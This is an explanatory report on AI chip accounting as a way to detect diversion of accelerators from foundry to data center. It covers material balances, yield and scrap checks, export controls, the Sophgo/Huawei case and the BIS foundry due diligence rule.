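# Accounting for AI chips from the factory to the data center, as a way to detect diversion

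## What chip accounting is and how the balance works

Chip accounting is a proposed way of finding out whether AI chips have gone missing. The method is to add up the chips that factories made and vendors delivered, subtract those that moved away or broke, and compare the result with the number inspectors can find. A shortfall may mean smuggling, but it may also mean that a shipment is late or that a clerk mistyped a serial number. Much of the work is distinguishing between these causes.

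Banks have long used this technique to account for cash, and nuclear regulators have used it for uranium and plutonium. Researchers worked out how to apply it to AI chips in 2023. It looks feasible for AI chips because very few companies make nearly all of the ones worth counting.

### From wafer to data center

Chip accounting covers accelerators, which companies build for training and running AI models in data centers. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and B200, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Google's TPU. Gaming cards can run AI software too, but most proposals leave them out, partly because they lack the fast links between chips that large training runs need and partly to avoid inspections of people's homes.

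AI chips differ a good deal in computing power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on specification sheets, and real performance can differ from them. By this measure, the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

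H100-equivalents are useful for measuring how much computing power somebody holds, but they are poorly suited to stocktaking, because an inspector in a server room counts physical chips. A loss of 1,000 TPUv7s equals a loss of 2,300 H100s in H100-equivalents, but the number of missing chips is very different. The balance described below therefore counts whole chips.

An accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a foundry prints many copies of a circuit. The foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan, working from designs by Nvidia, Google, AMD or Amazon. Huawei designs the main Chinese accelerators. Cutting the wafer produces dies, the small rectangles that do the computing. These logic dies need fast memory beside them, which is added in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC uses a process called CoWoS, which sets the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin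 layer of silicon wiring (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in quantity. The finished package goes onto a circuit board, and server makers such as Supermicro, Dell, Asus and Aivres build the boards into servers. Some servers go straight to the data center that ordered them, while others pass through distributors and resellers first.

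The upstream part of this chain is very narrow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor chips, counts fewer than two dozen plants in the world that could make chips below 14 nanometers in 2023, and argues that this makes a register of accelerators easier to enforce than one for an ordinary commodity. The packaging step is narrower still. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. A count of TSMC's most advanced wafers would therefore mostly cover parts for other products, such as phones, PCs and networking equipment, whereas nearly everything that leaves a CoWoS line is an AI chip.

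Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Between the packaging plant and these owners, however, many more firms handle the chips during server assembly, distribution and resale. This is where chips have been diverted, meaning moved to an owner, place or use other than the declared or permitted one. In all the known cases, the chips went through middlemen, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

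### Export controls and the first proposals

Diversion became a problem because the United States restricted sales to China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department put export controls on all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and in October 2023 it tightened and broadened the rules. Nvidia had developed a chip that complied with these limits, the H20, but in April 2025 the department began requiring a license for it too. Policy has since loosened. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and in January 2026 it replaced a presumption of denial for some advanced chips with case-by-case review, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes. By July 2026 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, had confirmed to Congress that Chinese firms had bought an undisclosed number of Nvidia's H200s, according to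 *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Once licensed H200s are in Chinese data centers, finding an H200 there no longer proves a violation, so an investigator has to identify the individual chip.

The first detailed proposals for chip accounting appeared in 2023, soon after the first export controls, and were aimed at verifying rules on AI training rather than detecting diversion. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how governments could check that nobody was training a large AI model in breach of agreed rules, and suggested that such a check might allow the United States and China to prevent or reverse some export restrictions. The scheme relies mainly on random inspection, in which a verifier picks some of an owner's chips and reads the logs of their activity. This works only if the verifier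 has a complete list of the owner's chips. An owner who keeps 10,000 chips off the list can run a forbidden project on them while every listed chip passes inspection.

So Shavit added a directory of chip owners. An international consortium of governments would monitor production at the few advanced factories. Wafers and dies would then move under a chain of custody, a documented sequence of holders, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, the consortium would record its unique identifier in the directory with the owner's name. Owners would report resales and breakages, and the random inspections would also test whether the directory was still accurate. If one owner reported many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, that alone could trigger an investigation.

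An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors might verify "AI chip accounts" under a hypothetical treaty. States would report the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of their AI chips and the machines that make them to an international organization. They would keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between these for a limited time. Baker lists the ways a state might cheat and matches each with inspection methods, most of which have close precedents in nuclear inspection. The appendix argues that such accounts could be checked with methods that states have accepted before, but it expressly makes no recommendation.

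Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list the registry of supply and the chain of custody as separate mechanisms. The distinction is useful because one can know how many chips a company sold without knowing who has them now. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that auditors don't need to check every chip or every seller, because a data center capable of a frontier training run needs so many chips that random audits would probably find some evidence of a diversion that large.

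Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give several reasons to count chips even though large data centers are visible from space. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips; advances in distributed training may let scattered sites work as one; and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar view. As dangerous AI projects come to need fewer chips, they can use smaller sites that blend in with ordinary buildings, so the search for hidden facilities eventually fails. Tracking each new chip from the factory still works in principle, though thefts in transit get easier when a thief needs fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, leaving aside legal, commercial and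 sovereignty problems that may well be harder to solve.

### Smugglers and states

Enforcing export controls and verifying an international agreement would use much the same ledger, but the people trying to defeat it would be very different.

An export-control agency wants to know whether the chips it allowed out of the country went where the exporter said. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides this into checking the end location, the end user and the end use. Accounting helps with the location and the user but not the use, because even a complete count of the chips in a data center does not show what they are computing. The adversary is a resourceful smuggler or buyer with a front company. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with trade and corporate data and identified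 three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes. A smuggler can forge invoices and invent companies but does not control TSMC's production records or Nvidia's sales ledger, so the agency can take the number of chips made as roughly given and concentrate on where they went.

Under an agreement between states, even that number is open to doubt. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that spends billions of dollars on a secret AI project, perhaps billions more on deceiving inspectors, and has physical access to the chips throughout. Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" for a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. Such a government can also pressure the firms under its jurisdiction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*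 (2025) proposes a "census" of existing chips based on chip makers' records, but acknowledges that states may be able to get those records falsified, which would make it hard to prove that no secret government data center exists.

The same records can therefore be good evidence for catching smugglers but poor evidence for checking another country's declaration. American officials chasing a smuggler can rely on Nvidia's shipping records, but a Chinese inspector checking an American declaration would have reason not to. An American inspector would have the same reason to doubt Huawei's records.

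### The balance

An account of this kind always covers an area with a boundary, which could be a country, a company or a single building, and a period between two counts. For that area and period:

**book stock = opening stock + production + arrivals − departures − documented losses**

**discrepancy = book stock − chips found**

The book stock is the number of chips that should be in the area. It equals the opening stock established by the previous count, plus production inside the area and arrivals from outside, minus departures and documented losses. Documented losses are chips recorded as burned out or shredded. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the difference between the book stock and the physical count "material unaccounted for".

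A hypothetical country that makes AI chips starts the year with 1,000,000 of them and produces 500,000 more. It imports none and exports 95,000, and owners document the loss of 5,000.

Book stock: 1,000,000 + 500,000 + 0 − 95,000 − 5,000 = 1,400,000

Chips found: 1,388,000

Discrepancy: 1,400,000 − 1,388,000 = 12,000

The difference is a little under 1 percent of the book stock, which is weak evidence of diversion at this stage. The inspectors look for ordinary causes. Shipping papers show that 7,000 chips were in transit from warehouses to data centers on the day of the count. Owners had sent 2,000 back to the vendor for replacement, and nobody had updated the books. Clerical errors, such as a delivery entered twice, explain another 1,500.

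12,000 − 7,000 − 2,000 − 1,500 = 1,500

These last 1,500 chips, roughly one in every 930 on the books, are unexplained. Whether that number is alarming depends on how accurate the counts are, but it gives investigators a much better starting point than the original 12,000.

Inspectors need to check the explanations as carefully as the count. Chips in transit should arrive within weeks, so if the same 7,000 serial numbers are still listed as in transit at the next count, the explanation is false. Besides a time limit on transit, Baker suggests that sites could be required to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that an operator cannot always claim that the chips an inspector wants to see have just left. For clerical errors, the IAEA requires every correction to identify the earlier entry it corrects. Without such a rule, owners could attribute any missing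 chip to clerical error.

The count at the end of one period is the starting count for the next, so the hypothetical country begins its new year with only the chips that inspectors verified, and the missing 1,500 no longer appear in the books. If a smuggler removed 1,500 chips every year, each year's balance would show the same modest difference, even as the total loss grew. The IAEA therefore also defines a cumulative figure, the sum of the differences over several periods.

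A country's balance can also miss chips that disappear between countries. The 95,000 exported chips reduce the exporter's book stock whether or not they reach the importer named on the form. If only 90,000 arrive, the exporter's balance still closes, and so does the importer's, provided the importer books only what it received. The missing 5,000 show up only when someone compares the two sets of records. The IAEA calls this a shipper/receiver difference, and for a trade that runs through several countries it may be more informative than any one country's balance. If every country kept compatible books, imports and exports would cancel once all shipments had landed, and the world's book stock would be the opening stock plus production minus losses.

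A rough balance already exists for one company, the Singapore cloud provider Megaspeed. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's catalogue of the servers at Megaspeed's sites came to the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap is about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports. Epoch AI does not treat this as proof of smuggling, and its model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. Without shipping papers and return records, outsiders cannot work out how much of the gap comes from chips that were shipped elsewhere or returned.

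### Bulk and items

The invented example treated every chip as a separate object, which isn't yet possible at the start of production. A foundry knows how many wafers it has processed, but the number of working accelerators they will yield depends on how many dies and packages fail along the way. Accounting at this stage is bulk accounting, which tracks quantities such as wafers or revenue, rather than item accounting, which tracks individually identified objects.

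Outsiders who estimate chip production also use bulk accounting, usually based on money. Epoch AI works from company revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and media reports. Most of its 90 percent intervals run from the middle estimate divided by about 1.5 to the middle estimate multiplied by about 1.5, so an estimate of 500,000 chips would have a range of about 330,000 to 750,000. Such estimates are useful for judging the size of the industry, but they are too imprecise to reveal a shortage of 1,500 chips.

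A chip passes from bulk to item accounting when it receives its own identifier. From then on, that particular chip is either where it should be or it isn't, and manufacturing losses can't make this uncertain. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, the difference between the records and the physical inventory should be zero at a site that holds only items. Any other result is a serious problem, because it means that an item has been lost, diverted or misplaced, or that the bookkeeping is inadequate. At a plant that processes material in bulk, some difference is normal because measurements are inexact and some material stays in the equipment.

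The identifier works only if someone records it at every handover and reads it again at the count. If a customs form lists only "200 servers", any 200 servers would match it.

Totals can also hide losses that serial numbers would reveal. The discrepancy is negative when inspectors find more chips than the books account for, so a surplus can offset a loss. If 1,500 registered chips disappear and 1,500 unregistered ones take their places in the racks, the discrepancy is zero. Comparing serial numbers would reveal both the missing chips and the unregistered ones. The NRC warns that in nuclear material accounting, even a zero difference is not evidence that nothing was stolen.

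Chip accounting has to connect the two methods at some point between the wafer and the server, and that connection is vulnerable. If a packaging plant produces more working chips than it registers, the surplus will be missing from the records even if every later count is perfect.

### Absent, undeclared and unrecorded chips

A chip can escape control in three ways. An owner may declare a chip that is no longer at its declared site. A chip with a proper production record may never appear in any owner's declaration. Or nobody may have recorded the chip's manufacture. The table shows the same invented country with 1,500 chips diverted by each route, assuming its books and counts are otherwise perfect. The declared inventory is the number of chips owners report holding, and the chips found are those inspectors count at declared sites.

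| What happened to the 1,500 chips | Book stock | Declared inventory | Chips found | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared but absent | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 | 1,398,500 | 1,500 |
| Made and recorded, never declared | 1,400,000 | 1,398,500 | 1,398,500 | 1,500 |
| Never recorded as made | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 | 0 |

The balance most easily detects chips that are declared but absent. The register names an owner and a site, and an inspector who goes there finds the rack empty or holding something else. Chips sold to a false customer would also be missing from their declared site. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes how Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. On that account, TSMC could name its customer, but the customer was a front, so production figures alone would have looked normal. Visiting the named buyer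 with a list of its purchases would have been a better test.

Undeclared chips produce the same discrepancy, but an accountant can spot it before inspectors visit any site, because the declared inventory is already smaller than the book stock. This works only if the book stock comes from the records of manufacturers and vendors. If the accountant builds it from the owners' declarations, the undeclared chips are missing from both the book stock and the declared inventory, so the balance shows no discrepancy. Even when a discrepancy does appear, it gives the number of undeclared chips but not their location.

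At present such a gap would be very large. Koopmanschap and Barten report, using Epoch AI's data, that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced through public information to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. This doesn't imply wrongdoing, because the estimate rests on public sources rather than declarations. But the opening stock, a round number in the invented example, would in practice be among the least reliable figures in the first year's accounts.

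The balance cannot detect chips that nobody recorded as made. They are missing from both the book stock and the declarations, and inspectors do not expect to find them, so the balance comes out at zero, as if nothing were wrong. Baker describes three ways this can happen: a known factory under-reports its output, a known factory runs undeclared machines, or a state builds a secret factory. The remedies are separate from the balance and involve monitoring what factories buy, what they ship and who buys chip-making equipment. A false certificate of destruction has much the same effect, because it removes chips from the book stock when they can still be used elsewhere. To prevent this, Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction, or that owners store old chips until they are obsolete. A count can reveal unrecorded chips only if somebody installs them at a site that inspectors visit,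 where they would not match the records.

This blind spot is tolerable for export controls, since smugglers do not run foundries, but it is the main worry for an agreement between states. Opinions about how serious it is depend on how hard a secret chip factory would be to build. Koopmanschap and Barten think that covert plants cannot produce frontier AI chips today because they would need to be too large and complex, and expect this to hold for some years. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about a known factory that under-reports its output with its government's help.

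The nuclear record partly supports both the hope and the worry. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. The same safeguards repeatedly failed to detect facilities that states had never declared. But uranium comes from many sources and passes through relatively scattered plants, while an inspector looking for unrecorded accelerators would have far fewer factories to watch.

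## Counting output at the foundry and the packaging plant

The balance uses a single number for production, but making the chips takes several months and often more than one factory. Each step from the blank wafer to the tested package leaves a record. An accountant with all the records could check them against each other, but the records are spread across several firms.

### Wafers, dies and packages

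| Stage | Quantity to count | Who usually has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Wafers started, finished and scrapped | Foundry |
| Wafer test | Dies that pass and dies that fail | Foundry, chip designer or a contract test company |
| Handover | Good dies sent and received | Sender and packaging plant |
| Memory supply | Memory stacks shipped, received and used | Memory maker, buyer and packaging plant |
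| Packaging | Packages started and scrapped | Packaging plant |
| Final test | Packages that pass | Packaging plant or test company, and chip designer |

The packaging plant may belong to the foundry, as TSMC's CoWoS lines do, or to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT). *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes OSATs as third parties that offer manufacturing and testing services, including assembly.

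Chip designers also keep inventory records, but not all in the same way. According to Epoch AI, a die enters Nvidia's inventory when TSMC hands it over. It then spends one to four weeks in wafer testing and cutting, and about eight more in packaging, assembly and final testing. Google and Amazon leave manufacturing to outside partners, so their balance sheets don't include finished TPUs and Trainium chips that haven't shipped. An inspector would have to ask a partner such as Broadcom how many TPUs were waiting in a warehouse.

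Shipper/receiver differences can arise between these firms, as they do between countries. If SK Hynix ships 250,000 memory stacks to a packaging plant and the plant records receiving 240,000, someone has to explain the difference of 10,000. Item accounting can begin as early as wafer test, when chip makers can burn an identifier into each die.

### Yield and scrap

It is tempting to skip most of these counts and work out the number of good dies from the number of wafers, since wafers are fewer and easier to count. Suppose an invented foundry finishes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each and reports a yield of 70 percent:

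1,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 42,000 good dies

If the true yield is 73 percent, the foundry has 43,800 good dies, 1,800 (4.3 percent) more than it reported.

The wafer count is correct in both cases. The foundry's purchases of silicon, chemicals and electricity also look the same, because a wafer takes the same materials and electricity to make whether 42 or 44 of its dies work. A yield of 70 percent would not look suspicious either, since Epoch AI puts die yields at the most advanced process generations at typically 50 to 85 percent, with lower yields for larger dies. An inspector who knew only that range and the number of wafers could estimate that the foundry had made between 30,000 and 51,000 good dies, a range too wide to be much help in finding 1,800 missing ones.

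So the inspector needs the test results. The test machine passes or fails every die, and the two totals must add up to 60,000. The inspector can then check the reported yield by counting the rejects. A foundry that reports a 70 percent yield should have 18,000 rejected dies, but if the true yield is 73 percent, it will have only 16,200, which is 1,800 too few. This check requires someone to keep the scrap until an inspector has seen it. The rules also have to define what counts as a failure, since a die with a few faulty circuits may be good enough for a cheaper product.

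Packaging adds a smaller uncertainty of the same kind. Epoch AI models yields of 95 to 99 percent for the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat less for the newer version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. If the invented accelerator contains one logic die, 42,000 dies would become between 39,900 and 41,580 working packages. That range of 1,680 packages is nearly as large as the number of dies hidden at the foundry. When a package fails, its logic die and memory are lost too, so a plant that exaggerates its failures can set aside complete accelerators. These are worth far more to a smuggler than bare dies, so inspectors have good reason to watch the plant destroy the failed packages.

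Memory purchases can reveal the hidden dies later. Suppose each accelerator in the invented example needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging 42,000 of them takes 252,000 stacks, and packaging the extra 1,800 takes another 10,800. Someone has to buy those extra stacks from one of three main manufacturers, each of which has its own sales records. A foundry can misreport its yield without outside help, but turning the surplus dies into accelerators usually requires parts from firms that may not be involved in the scheme.

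### Checking one input against another

Outsiders can already attempt a crude version of this check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of the world's advanced logic, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory went into the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The estimates are meant to show who used scarce manufacturing capacity, not to find missing chips, but accounting for chips would need the same arithmetic.

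One half of the model is demand. Epoch AI starts from its estimates of chip sales and works backward to the parts. For logic, the calculation is:

**wafers needed = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

With a packaging yield of 97 percent, the invented plant produces 40,740 accelerators. Dividing 40,740 by (60 × 0.70 × 0.97) gives the original 1,000 wafers. Similar formulas give the number of packaging wafers and the amount of memory.

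Epoch AI estimates the supply of wafers, packaging and memory from different kinds of evidence. TSMC publishes its revenue by process generation, so Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. For example, revenue of $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, at about $20,000 each, implies about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI then assumes that TSMC has 90 percent of the world's advanced capacity and scales up to a world total. TSMC does not publish its capacity for CoWoS packaging, so Epoch AI takes industry analysts' year-end figures, such as 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and draws a straight line between them. It measures memory supply in dollars, using Micron's estimates of the whole market ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025) and suppliers' revenues and market shares.

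All of these figures are estimates. The best indication of how far off they may be is a comparison with the analysis firm SemiAnalysis's own estimate of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafer shipments in 2025. Epoch AI's figures are higher in every quarter, by 13, 6, 11 and 4 percent. One likely reason is that Epoch AI assumes a single price all year, while the real average shifts with the mix of customers and products. Over the year, the two estimates differ by about 93,000 wafers. Most 3-nanometer wafers don't carry AI chips, but that many wafers of the invented accelerator would yield 3.9 million good dies.

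Timing is another source of error. Epoch AI assumes that a foundry finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator ships, and that packaging and memory come in about 8 weeks before. A plant that ships 5,000 accelerators a week would therefore have around 50,000 dies between the finished wafer and shipment. But Epoch AI gives a range of 8 to 14 weeks for logic, so the number could be from 40,000 to 70,000. An accountant who assumed a lag of 10 weeks when it was really 14 could report 20,000 dies missing when they were still in the packaging line. With a 10-week lag, Epoch AI estimates the four designers' share of advanced logic in 2025 at about 10 percent. Its other estimate, 12 percent, uses a 16-week lag but also differs in other assumptions.

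Some chips have been made but not sold. Nvidia's inventory stood at $21.4 billion in January 2026: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. To estimate how many chips this represents, Epoch AI takes the 70 to 80 percent that probably relates to data-center GPUs and divides it by what the chips cost to make, because companies value inventory at cost rather than selling price. Nvidia had been holding some of this stock until it got permission to ship it to China. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the export restrictions of April 2025 stranded another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. Anyone who compared chips made with chips delivered without accounting for inventory would have wrongly concluded that a huge number had been diverted.

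AMD's stock of AI accelerators is harder to estimate because the company does not report them separately from its other data-center products. Epoch AI puts their share at between 15 and 70 percent. It has no stock figures for Google and Amazon, so it estimates their stock from their projected output for early 2026, which it bases on the previous year's trend or on Broadcom's sales forecasts.

Even so, the method can detect a large shift in supply. Supply that the four designers did not use goes into a row called "Other", which combines other companies' purchases with idle capacity, stock and error. That row came to 36 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, or about $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024, then fell to 15 percent the next quarter. Epoch AI connects the jump with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American restrictions took effect at the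 end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone had sent about 7 million stacks to China that month, worth perhaps $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion.

That purchase was more than a sixth of the world's quarterly supply, and analysts already knew to look for it. The model is much too coarse to detect smaller amounts. In the first quarter of 2025, the four designers appear to have used 99 percent of all CoWoS capacity, and in a meaningful share of Epoch AI's simulations, their estimated use exceeded the total.

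TSMC's own records would remove most of these uncertainties. They would replace estimates based on prices and market shares, because TSMC knows how many wafers it made of each design and for which customer. It also knows when each batch started and finished, which would replace the assumed average lag, and it knows the actual yield wherever it does the testing. An accountant could then compare the dies made for one product with the memory and packaging used for it, week by week. But even perfect foundry records would have looked normal in the case that most exposed the weakness of controls on chip production.

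### Sophgo and Huawei

Huawei is on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist that bars it from receiving goods made with American technology. The restriction covers chips from TSMC, whose factories use American equipment, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. But Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain, was not on the list. Sophgo ordered a logic die from TSMC that turned out to match the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator.

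In the autumn of 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian chip analysis firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Earlier reports had credited the chip to SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments, Evertiq reported, and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to clear itself. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometers or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

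Estimates of the number of dies vary. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). CSIS put the figure at more than 2 million. *Moolenaar* (2026), a House Select Committee on China press release about a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, gives only "millions" for 2023 and 2024. These are outside estimates, not figures from TSMC's ledger. They count logic dies, and the number of accelerators Huawei could make from them depends on its packaging losses, its memory supply and how many dies go into each product.

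The stockpile lasted for some time. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C too, along with an older type of memory.

Reuters's sources said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a fine that large would require orders worth at least about $500 million. For comparison, Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for shipping over $1.1 billion worth of hard disks to Huawei. The Commerce Department had taken no public action against TSMC when Reuters published its story in April 2025, and it does not appear to have announced a penalty since.

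How much TSMC should have known is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that a foundry cannot tell from a design who originally developed it or who will use it. But the article argues that this design should still have raised alarms, because it had tens of billions of transistors and came from a little-known company linked to bitcoin mining. Heim thinks TSMC should not have made the chip because the design was for AI and the customer had its headquarters in China.

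Nobody has alleged that TSMC hid production or reported a false yield, so no die seems to have been missing from its books. An inspector who added up the wafers, good dies, scrap and shipments would have found no discrepancy, because the deception was about the customer's identity.

The case also shows how production records can help after dies have been diverted. A teardown of a single accelerator shows that one die was diverted, but not how many others were. If investigators also know how many dies of that design the foundry made, and for whom, they can put an upper limit on the total. The actual number may be lower, because some of the dies may have gone into Sophgo's own products or never left a warehouse.

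According to Moolenaar, the dies that reached Huawei were unpackaged, so a count of what leaves TSMC's CoWoS lines would have missed them. Those lines are probably the best place in the chain to count Nvidia's chips, but an account of AI chips needs to cover dies that leave the foundry unpackaged as well as finished packages.

### The foundry due diligence rule

American regulators at BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that makes it harder to order dies under a false description. Under the older guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips below that threshold could also exceed the legal performance limits, and that a customer could order a die just under the threshold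 and then pay an OSAT to build it into something more powerful.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. If a foundry or packaging firm wants to export a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a finer one, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled AI accelerator that needs a license. To get around the presumption, the exporter needs a statement about the chip from somebody BIS trusts. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* sets out who that can be:

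- an "approved" designer, from a list that began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet;
- an "authorized" designer, which has its headquarters in Taiwan or a close American ally, has no Chinese parent, and agrees to give the foundry information for BIS;
- the foundry itself, if it does the packaging;
- an approved OSAT, from a list that began with 24 companies.

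Packaging firms have this role because they see the final product. A foundry knows which process it used, but it may not know how many dies end up in one package or whether the package also includes memory. An approved OSAT can vouch for the approximate number of transistors in the whole package. The limit is about 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory.

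The rule also requires foundries to report to BIS every quarter which controlled chips they have sold for each authorized designer, with product names and quantities. They must attach a questionnaire about the customer, covering, among other things, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. But foundries do not have to file these reports for approved designers, so the reports leave out Nvidia's chips, which matter most to a chip register. The exemption makes sense for BIS's purpose, which was to monitor unfamiliar customers, but it means the reports cannot supply the production figure in a balance.

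The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo. A company headquartered in China can be neither approved nor authorized, and an honest OSAT could hardly have certified an Ascend as a small chip. A front company in Taiwan with a clean ownership record would be harder to stop, because it could qualify as an authorized designer. The foundry would then be relying on a questionnaire and its own suspicions. TSMC does seem to have become more suspicious, since Tom's Hardware reports that it dropped a Singapore customer, PowerAIR, after an internal investigation.

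For more than a year it was not entirely clear whether the rule still applied. It was tied to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. In his letter, which the committee publicized in August 2026, Moolenaar complained that this had left it unclear whether a foundry could skip the checks when exporting bare dies to unapproved designers outside China. Many companies seem to have assumed they could not. BIS had also acted as though the rule still applied. In April 2026, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approved status.

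BIS's regulation *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry presumption, and it leaves fewer ways around that presumption for designers in countries that face a license requirement for advanced AI chips. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries. The regulation took effect on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

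이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS had sharply cut back the fast track that approved packaging firms (OSATs) had provided for chip designers in third countries, to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies there. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), published three days after the regulation took effect, described how the change threatened chips for phones, televisions and cars, since many ordinary products use the decade-old 16- and 14-nanometer processes.

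### Production outside the count

Under an agreement between states, inspectors would also have to look for chips that were made but never recorded. Baker proposes separate checks for each way such chips could be made.

To detect under-reporting at a known factory, inspectors could install instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, watch for undeclared purchases of materials, and monitor everything that leaves the site through controlled gates around the clock. These checks should work well for detecting extra wafers. They would be less effective at detecting a false yield, because the 1,800 hidden dies in the example needed no additional machine time or materials. Only the gate checks might catch them, but 1,800 dies have about the same area as 30 wafers and would fit in a suitcase. Inspectors would be more likely to detect a false yield by checking the test machines'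 logs, the scrap and the memory makers' sales.

A known factory might also run undeclared machines. To find them, Baker suggests comparing the building with its plans to reveal hidden rooms, inspecting the site, and tracking sales by the companies that make the machines, perhaps with cameras at the most important suppliers. Monitoring these suppliers matters even more for finding an entirely secret factory, because inspectors cannot monitor a factory they don't know about. Satellites and intelligence agencies can also help find one, and inspectors can then visit a suspicious site at short notice.

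The nuclear precedent suggests that inspectors would depend heavily on intelligence agencies. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. Baker finds that it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence services in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. The IAEA's routine procedures did not lead it to the site in any of the four countries.

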